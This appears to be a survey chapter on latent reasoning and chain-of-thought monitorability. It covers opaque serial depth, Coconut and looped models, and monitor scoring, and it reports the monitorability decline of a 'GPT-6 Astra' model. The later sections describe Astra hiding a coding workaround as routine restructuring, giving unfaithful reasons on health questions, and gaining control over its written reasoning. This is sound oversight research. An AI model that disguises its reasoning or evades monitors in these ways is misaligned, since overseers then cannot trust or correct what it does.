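Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists a thousand swaps of the cups. A person can find the ball by updating its position after every swap. A transformer that answers immediately has the same number of layers to work with however long the list is. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish in about ten rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

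*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of steps it writes. The results below, from this paper and earlier work, are for an input of length *n*.

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which a highly parallel circuit of fixed depth can solve |
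| About log *n* | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

With about *n*² steps, for instance, a transformer can determine whether any route leads from one place to another in a network of one-way streets. The claim that it needs more than a few steps for such problems depends on standard but unproven conjectures in complexity theory. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, in which written steps let a model with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

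These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. A model with dozens of layers could, in principle, track an enormous number of swaps by combining them in pairs, so the theorems do not establish how hard a real question must be before a real model has to write out intermediate steps. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The proofs also do not require the steps to be legible. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the transformer imitates a simple computer one operation at a time, and the symbols it writes could be a code that no person knows.

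### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind made the argument quantitative. They defined a system's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can carry out without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written word. To measure it, they break the network down into a circuit of elementary operations, each on at most two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path. They don't count layers because it is unclear what should count as one. Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so published figures are upper bounds.

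A network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output takes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights at once, adds the results in two rounds of pairs, and applies the function, which takes four. The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, which takes three.

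The same method gives Google's Gemma 3 27B a depth of at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the length of the text. At its maximum length of 131,072 word-pieces, this is 11,662. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps, and a long chain of thought adds no more than its length does, because every written word starts the count again. If the model fed its activations back to itself for 100 runs without writing anything, the bound would be about 1.2 million.

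A model's opaque serial depth depends on which steps count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma produces a block of text by revising it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't read its intermediate states, but only 1.1 times if they can.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that a developer can apply before training. A written step counts as a break in the opaque path if pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, if nobody has since added outputs of another kind, and if nobody has retrained the model to use its words as a code for something else. For an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of length *S*, the depth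 is then roughly

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers and 131,072 word-pieces, that is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width to 16,384 adds 240, whereas running all the layers twice adds another 5,160. By this measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

Under the rule, a chain of thought counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Opaque serial depth therefore measures how much unwritten reasoning a design permits, not how legible the written reasoning is or how much of the permitted depth the model uses.

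### Coconut: feeding the last activation back

Hao and colleagues built the best-known model that reasons without putting its steps into words. An ordinary model uses the final vector *h* at the last position to choose each word, and the next run takes that word's own vector, called its embedding, as input. Their method, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), skips the word and uses *h* directly as the next input.

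A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. If the question has *i* positions including the marker, and *e*(*x*) is the embedding of word *x*, the input to a later run at position *t* is

[*e*(*x*₁), …, *e*(*xᵢ*), *hᵢ*, *hᵢ*₊₁, …, *hₜ*₋₁]

After a fixed number of these latent steps, a second marker returns the model to words and it gives its answer.

The model first learns from written solutions to write every step. Later stages of training replace the first written step with one or two latent ones, then the first two steps, and so on until no text is left. Each stage trains the model only to predict the remaining text, so a latent step has to help with that prediction but doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced.

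Hao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8k) and two sets of logic puzzles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA (logic) | ProsQA (harder logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's training stages, but no latent steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
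| Immediate answer, trained without reasoning | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

Coconut was faster than reasoning in text, generating about 8 word-pieces or latent steps per arithmetic problem instead of 25. Its accuracy was almost nine percentage points lower on arithmetic, but almost twenty points higher on ProsQA, where the model must follow a chain of categories to work out whether someone belongs to an invented one.

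Hao and colleagues attribute that win to the model keeping several options open as it searches. In one puzzle, they made it switch to words after one latent step, and it gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". When it switched after two latent steps, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through a different first step. If the model had written out its reasoning, it would have had to choose one category at the start.

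However, the third row of the table suggests that almost all of the gain came from the training, because a model that went through the same training stages without latent steps scored 95.5% on ProsQA. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) found further evidence for this by interrupting latent reasoning early. They tested Coconut and a similar method, CODI, each with GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. On both sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as they did with all of them. Models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their written reasoning before their answers settled.

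They then trained models that could answer immediately, after latent steps or after written steps. All three modes now had the same training data. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning always scored within 0.4 percentage points of answering immediately. On GSM8k, written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Latent reasoning beat answering immediately by at most 5.9 points, and in one of the four models it was 2.4 points worse.

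CODI looks better when each model has only one way of answering. With Llama, it reached 56.0% on GSM8k, compared with 59.4% for text, while generating fewer than half as many steps and word-pieces. On this evidence, replacing the text can save time at a small loss of accuracy, but small models have not yet done better at arithmetic by reasoning through the wider channel than by reasoning in words. We don't know whether that would hold for models thousands of times larger.

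### Recurrent depth: running the same layers again

A developer can also keep the words and let the model compute for longer between them. Geiping and colleagues did this by running some of its layers in a loop. Their model has three parts: two opening layers *P*, four core layers *R* and two closing layers *C*. For an input *x* and a chosen number of loops *r*, it computes

*e* = *P*(*x*)
*s*₀ = random numbers
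*sᵢ* = *R*(*e*, *sᵢ*₋₁), for *i* = 1, …, *r*
*p* = *C*(*sᵣ*)

where *p* contains the probabilities for the next word. The core layers receive the original input *e* on every loop as well as the result of the previous one, which keeps the process stable. Only 8 layers have weights of their own, but the effective depth is 2 + 4*r* + 2. With one loop that is 8 layers, and with 32 loops it is 132.

Training used a random number of loops, 32 on average, so that whoever runs the model can choose how many loops it uses. The program can also stop looping when the probabilities for the next word barely change. With that rule, the model took about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

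Unlike Coconut, the looped model still writes a word after each run and can write a chain of thought. Its opaque serial depth grows with the number of loops but not with the number of words. A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 different layers once. So a report that a model uses recurrent depth, like the unconfirmed ones about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is by itself weak evidence of how much the model can compute between words.

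Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion word-pieces. On GSM8k, where it also wrote out its steps, it solved 0% of problems with one loop and 34.8% with 32. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, extra loops stopped helping after about eight.

A model trained to loop many times is bound to do badly when it is stopped after one loop. A fairer comparison is with a model that had the same number of parameters and the same training data but always ran the core once. After training on 180 billion word-pieces, the looped model scored 9.0% on GSM8k and the single-pass model scored 1.8%. But the looped model also used far more computation, so this result doesn't show that looping uses computation better than, say, adding parameters would.

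Looping looks less impressive when models are compared by training computation, which is roughly proportional to parameters times the amount of text. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training their model took nearly as much computation per word-piece as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would. They trained it on 0.8 trillion word-pieces, so the product is about 26 × 10²¹. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 4 trillion, which gives 28 × 10²¹. It scored 61.9% on the same test. However, its developers had curated their data more carefully, and Geiping and colleagues had enough computing time for only one full run, with an untested mix of data.

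### Looped models at equal size and equal computation

Looped models do best when compared with ordinary models that have the same number of parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, each using four loops, matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. This helps when memory for the weights is limited. Looping saves less time and less memory for activations, because each loop runs the same layers again and, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, normally stores its own activations for every word.

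Results from 2026 that compare models at equal computation depend on what else is held equal. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained ordinary and looped models across a fiftyfold range of computation and found that looping a block of layers *r* times is equivalent to using about *r*^0.46 separate blocks. Four loops are equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks but take as long to run as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

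In that comparison, the looped model had fewer distinct parameters. *SMELT* (2026) removes this disadvantage by using mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks ("experts") but use only a few for each word. A developer can therefore add parameters with almost no extra computation per word. In one pair, the ordinary model ran its 12 layers once, while the looped model ran the middle six of its 12 layers twice, for a total of 18 layer runs. To offset the extra computation, the researchers narrowed the looped model's vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. They then restored the lost parameters by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. The two models matched to within about 4% in computation per word, total parameters and memory for earlier words.

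Looped models then predicted text better at every size, up to 54 billion parameters. They needed 6.8% to 10.0% less computation to reach the same loss at the smaller of two training budgets, and 14.7% to 18.0% less at ten times that budget. The estimated saving at another tenfold increase is about 20%, but two of the three uncertainty ranges reach down to zero, so it is uncertain whether the saving keeps growing. Two loops worked better than three or four because each extra loop forced the researchers to make the model narrower.

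A developer who avoided looping would therefore need about 7% to 22% more computation at these scales, far less than the 100 to 1,000 times as much that Gao and colleagues' sparse models need. The increase might be larger for reasoning than for predicting text in general. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that adding depth by looping improved performance on simple reasoning tasks 1.19 times as much as adding separate layers did.

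### Reading latent reasoning

The standard tool for reading a latent step is the logit lens. It takes the last part of a language model, which turns a vector into probabilities for words, and applies it to a vector that the model never turned into a word. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), for example, uses the lens to find where in a chain of calculations the correct intermediate value first becomes readable.

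In one problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. When the Coconut version of GPT-2 solved it without writing any steps, the lens showed 30 as the most likely word at one position, 40 at a later one and finally 70. These are the results of the steps a child would write: 10 × 3, 5 × 8 and 30 + 40.

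To test whether this was typical, they searched the ten most likely words at every latent step for a complete correct solution, allowing numbers from the question to fill gaps. They found one in 93% of the problems that this model answered correctly, and in 65% to 71% for the other three models. As a check, they also searched for solutions to unrelated problems, which they found only 2% to 8% of the time. They found the correct solution in 24% to 36% of the problems answered incorrectly.

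That search requires knowing the solution in advance. A second method guesses which calculation each latent step contains, then tests the guess by changing a number in the question. If Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, a step that computes 10 × 3 should change from 30 to 40. On 460 problems with suitable numbers, the method recovered a full solution for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model also lowered the rate by up to 49 points for Coconut, but barely changed it for CODI.

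Both methods show that the values are present, but not that the model uses them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed the question rather than the latent step, so their experiment was not a causal test like the swap of Texas for California. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports causal evidence of this kind in models with up to eight billion parameters, and argues that latent steps carry meaningful reasoning that researchers can steer.

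The experiment only partly settles whether the models needed the part of their latent reasoning that nobody could read. On the logic puzzles, they needed none of their latent steps. On arithmetic, stopping before any latent step changed many answers, so at least some of the steps mattered to those models. But nobody in this experiment removed only the unreadable part. In the 7% to 35% of correct answers without a recoverable solution, the model may have used an unfamiliar procedure, or a familiar one in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

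Coconut and CODI may also be unusually easy to read because both learned from written solutions. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without the stages that gradually replace text, it scored 14.4% on GSM8k, slightly worse than answering immediately. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pre-training, with no written steps to copy. Geiping and colleagues trained such a model and plotted its activations from one loop to the next. The values for some words settled quickly, while others moved in circles when a question involved numbers. The plots show regular behaviour, but not what the model was calculating.

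## Measurements on deployed frontier models

Deployed frontier models are far larger than the models in most of these experiments, and outsiders usually cannot retrain them with one part changed. Researchers instead test each model when it comes out. The main tests measure how much a reader can learn from a model's chain of thought, and how hard a problem the model can solve without writing out its reasoning.

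### How the monitorability score works

In a monitorability test, a language model called the monitor reads what another model wrote or did and tries to infer something about that model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 such evaluations across 24 environments. The monitor may see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

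In an intervention test, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint to the question, and the monitor has to detect that the change affected the answer. A process test uses a problem with only a few routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to use the model's reasoning or actions to predict a fact about the output that researchers can establish separately, such as whether a program cheats on the tests it should pass.

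The score for all three types is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. Suppose 50 of 250 programs cheat. If the monitor flags 40 of those 50 and clears 180 of the other 200, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other way of guessing at random does better. A monitor that clears every program would classify 80% of them correctly but score zero.

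Intervention tests also need to estimate how many answers the hint caused, because a hint is rarely responsible for every answer that agrees with it. If a model chooses answer C 20% of the time without the hint and 70% of the time with it, the hint accounts for (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.7, or about 71%, of the C answers given with the hint. A monitor shouldn't be expected to find traces of the hint in the rest.

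These percentages are estimates from 30 attempts with the hint and 30 without, so a hint that does nothing can seem to have an effect by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, say that OpenAI originally kept every problem on which the measured effect was positive. A hint that does nothing shows a positive effect about half the time, and the scoring then penalizes the monitor for missing an influence that never existed. They now use 18 of each 30 attempts to select problems with a clear effect, and calculate the score from the other 12. In one test, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a reinforcement learning run, but under the new method too few problems remained at that stage to report any score.

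A low score can mean that the text lacks the relevant information or that the monitor couldn't understand the text, and only the second is a failure of legibility. A model can also get a high score without giving a complete account. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips writing 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication, a step that any reader who knows the fact can fill in.

The monitor that reads the chain of thought in these tests is also an AI model. OpenAI found that larger monitors, and monitors that reasoned for longer, generally made better predictions from the same model's output. A chain of thought could therefore score well even if people find it hard to follow. The score also doesn't establish that the chain of thought influenced the answer, so *Monitorability as a Free Gift* measures that influence separately.

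Other developers have begun to use the score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, and finds that they perform equally well on the process tests. The comparison was possible partly because GLM-5.3-Flash exposes its full chain of thought.

### Paying for monitorability with computation

OpenAI concluded in December 2025 that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, though scores were very low on one test of whether a model's reasoning reveals sycophancy. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Models that reasoned at greater length were usually easier to monitor. Over two large reinforcement learning runs, the monitorability score rose at first and then changed little.

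Varying model size tested the trade-off more directly. A larger network does more computation for each word, so it can do more reasoning in its activations. To find out whether this makes larger models harder to monitor, OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pre-training computation, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the models at settings where they performed equally well.

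They found that a smaller model thinking for longer could match a larger one run at low reasoning effort and be easier to monitor, but this takes more computation. The computation needed to write a text is roughly proportional to the model's parameters times the number of words. For example, if a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,000 words and one with 10 billion needs 15,000 to reach the same result, the smaller model uses 1.5 times as much computation.

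The developer could instead have used that extra computation to let the larger model think for longer, which would have raised its performance slightly. OpenAI calls this lost performance a "monitorability tax". With a fixed computing budget, it is the legibility cost *C*(*L*) defined earlier, but with a required monitorability score instead of a legibility score. In OpenAI's results, giving up a small amount of capability produced a large gain in monitorability.

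This is better evidence than a comparison of products, because the models were deliberately built as one family. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the tradeoff might differ on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison also left out the time a user has to wait. A developer can make this tradeoff only where the smaller model can reach the required performance, which may not be true of the hardest tasks.

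A developer can also use the computation after the model has answered. OpenAI asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, while its original reasoning was still in context. This improved monitorability, especially when the first chain of thought was short. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought rather than the reply. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

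### No-CoT time horizons

A chain of thought (CoT) is most informative when the model cannot do the task without one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a transformer must use its written text as working memory when a task requires a long enough series of steps. Researchers estimate this threshold with a no-CoT time horizon. They collect problems, estimate how many minutes a capable person needs for each, and have the model answer without writing any reasoning first. The horizon is the human solving time at which the model succeeds on half the problems.

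In practice, they fit a curve to successes and failures on problems of many lengths:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a problem that takes a person *t* minutes, *h* is the horizon, and *k* determines how quickly success falls as *t* increases. The variable *t* measures difficulty for people, not how long the model takes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics before the model's release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute put Astra's time horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about a wider report AISI published in December, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models tested before it.

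*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds a similar range using a broader set of tasks, including science questions, puzzles and programming. The estimates are as follows.

| Model | Tasks | Horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Mixed | 3.0 minutes (range 50 seconds to 62 minutes) | *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | 3.6 minutes | AISI, in OpenAI's system card |
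| Highest among earlier models tested | Mathematics | About 6 minutes | AISI, in 凤凰网科技 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mathematics | 30.9 minutes | AISI, in OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mathematics | About 40 minutes | AISI, in 凤凰网科技 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mixed | 8 minutes to 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes | *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* |

The mixed-task researchers had expected slower progress. Using data up to April 2026, they made a median forecast that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected horizons to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

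Their estimate for Astra depends on a bold assumption, because their tests were nearly too easy for the model. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and fitting a curve cannot locate where a model fails if the tasks are too easy. The curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with almost no upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. Adding only three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, would give 43 minutes instead. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's results barely varied gives 9.2 minutes.

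When a reader asked what justified the zeros, the researchers answered that Astra does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so they would be surprised if it could solve day-long problems without writing out its reasoning. They accepted that the limitation is big.

The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 also covers the whole range for Astra, so the horizons alone don't establish that anything changed. The scores on individual benchmarks are more convincing. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. It rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. (Astra received a different instruction to answer immediately, which the researchers think made little difference.)

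With *h* = 18.7 and *k* = 0.554, the values from the adjusted fit, the formula gives Astra an 80% chance of success only on problems that take humans about a minute and a half, so a horizon of this length doesn't mean that Astra can reliably do 20 minutes of human work without writing. The formula still gives a 22% chance on problems of three hours. Astra's ability also varies greatly between types of problem. On KenKen, a number puzzle, its horizon is about 15 seconds.

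Contamination could have inflated the figures, as AISI acknowledges. If the training data contained the competition problems and their answers, Astra might have reproduced some of those answers instead of working them out. The second estimate doesn't fully rule this out, because its benchmarks are also public.

One result suggests that Astra wasn't only recalling memorized answers. When the researchers placed the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, its accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the network more positions at which to compute, which should help a model that is working out an answer more than one that has memorized it. This supports the idea that meaningless text can sometimes help a model by giving it room for latent reasoning. The gain on difficult science questions was under 4 points,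 and a shorter list of numbers lowered the score on one test of strategic reasoning.

### What changed in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Astra is a clear case of performance rising while monitorability falls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol. "Full-context" means the monitor saw the actions and outputs as well as the reasoning.

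A monitor could learn less from Astra's chains of thought mostly because they were shorter. OpenAI found that the shorter chains often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and that more of Astra's chains were empty or nearly empty. In three of the test environments, the gap between the two models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

In two others it did not. One tested whether a patient's stated opinion would sway the model's answer to a health question. The opinion did shift Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Anyone could follow this reasoning, so the problem is faithfulness.

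One test gave models a coding task they could not complete honestly. Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was getting around a constraint. OpenAI considers Astra's wording more ambiguous and less legible, but not necessarily a deliberate disguise.

However, a monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with its predecessor. In two environments the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In others, OpenAI traced the difference to a few cases or to mistakes by the monitor. Models' control over their written reasoning has also grown, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports for Astra.

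### Unusual vocabulary

People can still understand most of what Astra writes. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and that phrases with no clear meaning have become more frequent. AISI looked only at single replies, but it has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible in later turns of a long task.

Such text looks strange for several reasons. Some of it only omits grammatical words that a reader can easily supply, as when GPT-5.5 wrote "We need answer multiple choice". Some phrases are jargon that outsiders don't know. AISI expects context to explain some of Astra's odd vocabulary, such as references to the classification levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules for its models, but not all of it. The rest may resemble o3's strings of unrelated words, whose purpose researchers still dispute.

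Odd vocabulary is weak evidence of alien cognition. A private abbreviation may stand for a familiar idea, and phrases that don't help a model reach its answer would fail Schulz's deletion test. AISI's assessment describes how Astra's reasoning reads, but not whether the unclear phrases help Astra find answers.

### Rival explanations of the decline

Astra isn't an isolated case. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is greater general ability, changes in the networks' design, or how companies train them.

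OpenAI favours the first explanation. Its alignment researcher Tomek Korbak attributes Astra's decline to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. A more capable model needs fewer written steps to solve the same problem. If he is right, any developer who builds an equally capable model should expect a similar decline.

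*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, replies that the loss is too large for that. Based on Astra's general ability, it would have predicted a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, not the measured 30. This argument depends heavily on the measurement. The independent range starts at 8 minutes, which is within the prediction, and any contamination would have made the gap look larger.

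The commentary suggests that the architecture may contribute to the excess. It quotes a report in the technology publication *The Information* that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running text through the same layers more than once. In a public reply, Pachocki wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI says the design change had little effect on monitorability.

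If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is at most about as deep as GPT-4 would be with all its layers run twice, so it doesn't reason at great length between words, which some early readers of the report feared it did. But we can't tell from the figure how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. AISI's mathematics horizon grew more than eightfold between the two models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that growth a modest increase in depth could produce.

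Training could also explain much of the decline, since much of the decline came from shorter text. OpenAI warned in its December 2025 study that limits on reasoning length encourage models to reason less in writing. Anwar and colleagues' length penalty had that effect on a model without any change to its architecture. OpenAI also warned of less direct pressures, such as a model learning to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards.

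Companies can apply such pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded the chains of thought of some earlier models during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on their monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found OpenAI's evidence largely but not entirely reassuring. Pachocki points to a subtler change, in which models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the boundary around the unsupervised reasoning has become less clear.

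Comparing one released model with the next cannot settle the dispute. Suppose the change in a monitorability score, Δ*M*, depends on changes in pre-training (*P*), design (*D*) and later training (*T*):

Δ*M* = *a* Δ*P* + *b* Δ*D* + *c* Δ*T*

If the score falls by 0.10 while each of the three increases by one unit, then *a* = −0.10 with *b* and *c* both zero fits the data perfectly. So does *a* = −0.02, *b* = −0.05 and *c* = −0.03. Testing more generations doesn't help separate their effects if all three keep rising together, and there have been only a few generations to test.

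The explanations also overlap, because general ability depends on pre-training, design and later training. *The Information* reported that recurrent depth improved Astra's performance, so a looped design could reduce monitorability partly by making the model more capable. To learn whether the loss was avoidable, one would need to know how readable an equally capable model would have been if OpenAI had built it differently.

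That requires training models that differ in one respect at a time, which in practice only their developers can do. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks separately at pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and text written by other models. As proxies for monitorability, it uses how well a model performs without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability) and how well it can control its chain of thought.

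The finding on pre-training concerns perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *n* words or pieces of words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁))

where *P* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it gives every one of them a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

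OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pre-training reason better without a chain of thought. This is probably because documents often state an answer without showing the working. To predict such an answer, a network has to do the calculation in its activations before it produces the next word, so pre-training rewards this kind of reasoning.

Some architecture changes also improved no-CoT reasoning, while reinforcement learning and text from other models can increase control over the chain of thought. So the study supports parts of all three explanations, but it doesn't show how much each contributed to Astra's decline. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

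OpenAI also calls its two measures imperfect proxies. A model that can skip a step may still write it down, and Anwar and colleagues showed that training can make a model write more informatively. But lowering perplexity is one of developers' main goals. If lower perplexity by itself lets a model do more without writing out its steps, giving up recurrent depth may slow the growth of unwritten reasoning but will not stop it.

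## Comparisons of models with human perception, language and error

Monitorability tests measure what a reader can learn from a model's text. Researchers have to compare models with people doing the same task to find out whether the thinking behind the text is familiar or alien. Many have compared dozens of models at once to see whether better models are also more human-like. Most of this work concerns image recognition and reading, where psychologists had already collected a lot of data on people.

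### Measures of likeness

In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three pictures, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and picks the one least like the other two. To get a network's choice, researchers take its activation vector *x* for each picture and compute the similarity of each pair:

*S*ᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) / (|*x*ᵢ| |*x*ⱼ|)

If a network gives the cat and the dog a similarity score of 0.8, and gives the two pairs that include the candelabra 0.3 and 0.2, its odd one out is the candelabra. Random guessing matches people's choices a third of the time. Because people disagree with one another, no model could match more than about 67% of the judgements in THINGS, the best-known set of this kind.

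Representational similarity analysis compares a network with people across a whole set of pictures. Researchers make one table of how similar each pair of pictures is to the network and another of how similar each pair is to people, for example by asking people to arrange the pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. The correlation between the two tables is a measure of representational alignment. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) notes that people's choices vary, so researchers usually compare a network with an aggregate of many people. To compare a network with brain recordings, researchers often fit a regression that predicts each neuron's response from the network's activations, then test it on new pictures.

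Error consistency measures whether two observers make mistakes on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, start from how often two independent observers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ would both be right or both be wrong:

*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

If *c*_obs is how often this really happens, the error consistency is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

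Suppose a person and a network each recognize 80 of 100 pictures, so that *c*_exp = 0.68. If both are wrong on 12 pictures, both are right on 72, so *c*_obs = 0.84 and κ = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the accuracies are equal, a κ of 0.5 is what one would expect if the network copied the person half the time and responded independently otherwise.

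The score is harder to interpret when the network and the person differ in accuracy. Suppose the network recognizes 98 of the 100 pictures and the person also missed the other two. κ is then only 0.15, even though the person shares all of the network's errors. If the network recognizes all 100, κ is zero whatever the person does. A model that sees exactly as people do but makes fewer mistakes would therefore seem less human as its accuracy approached 100%.

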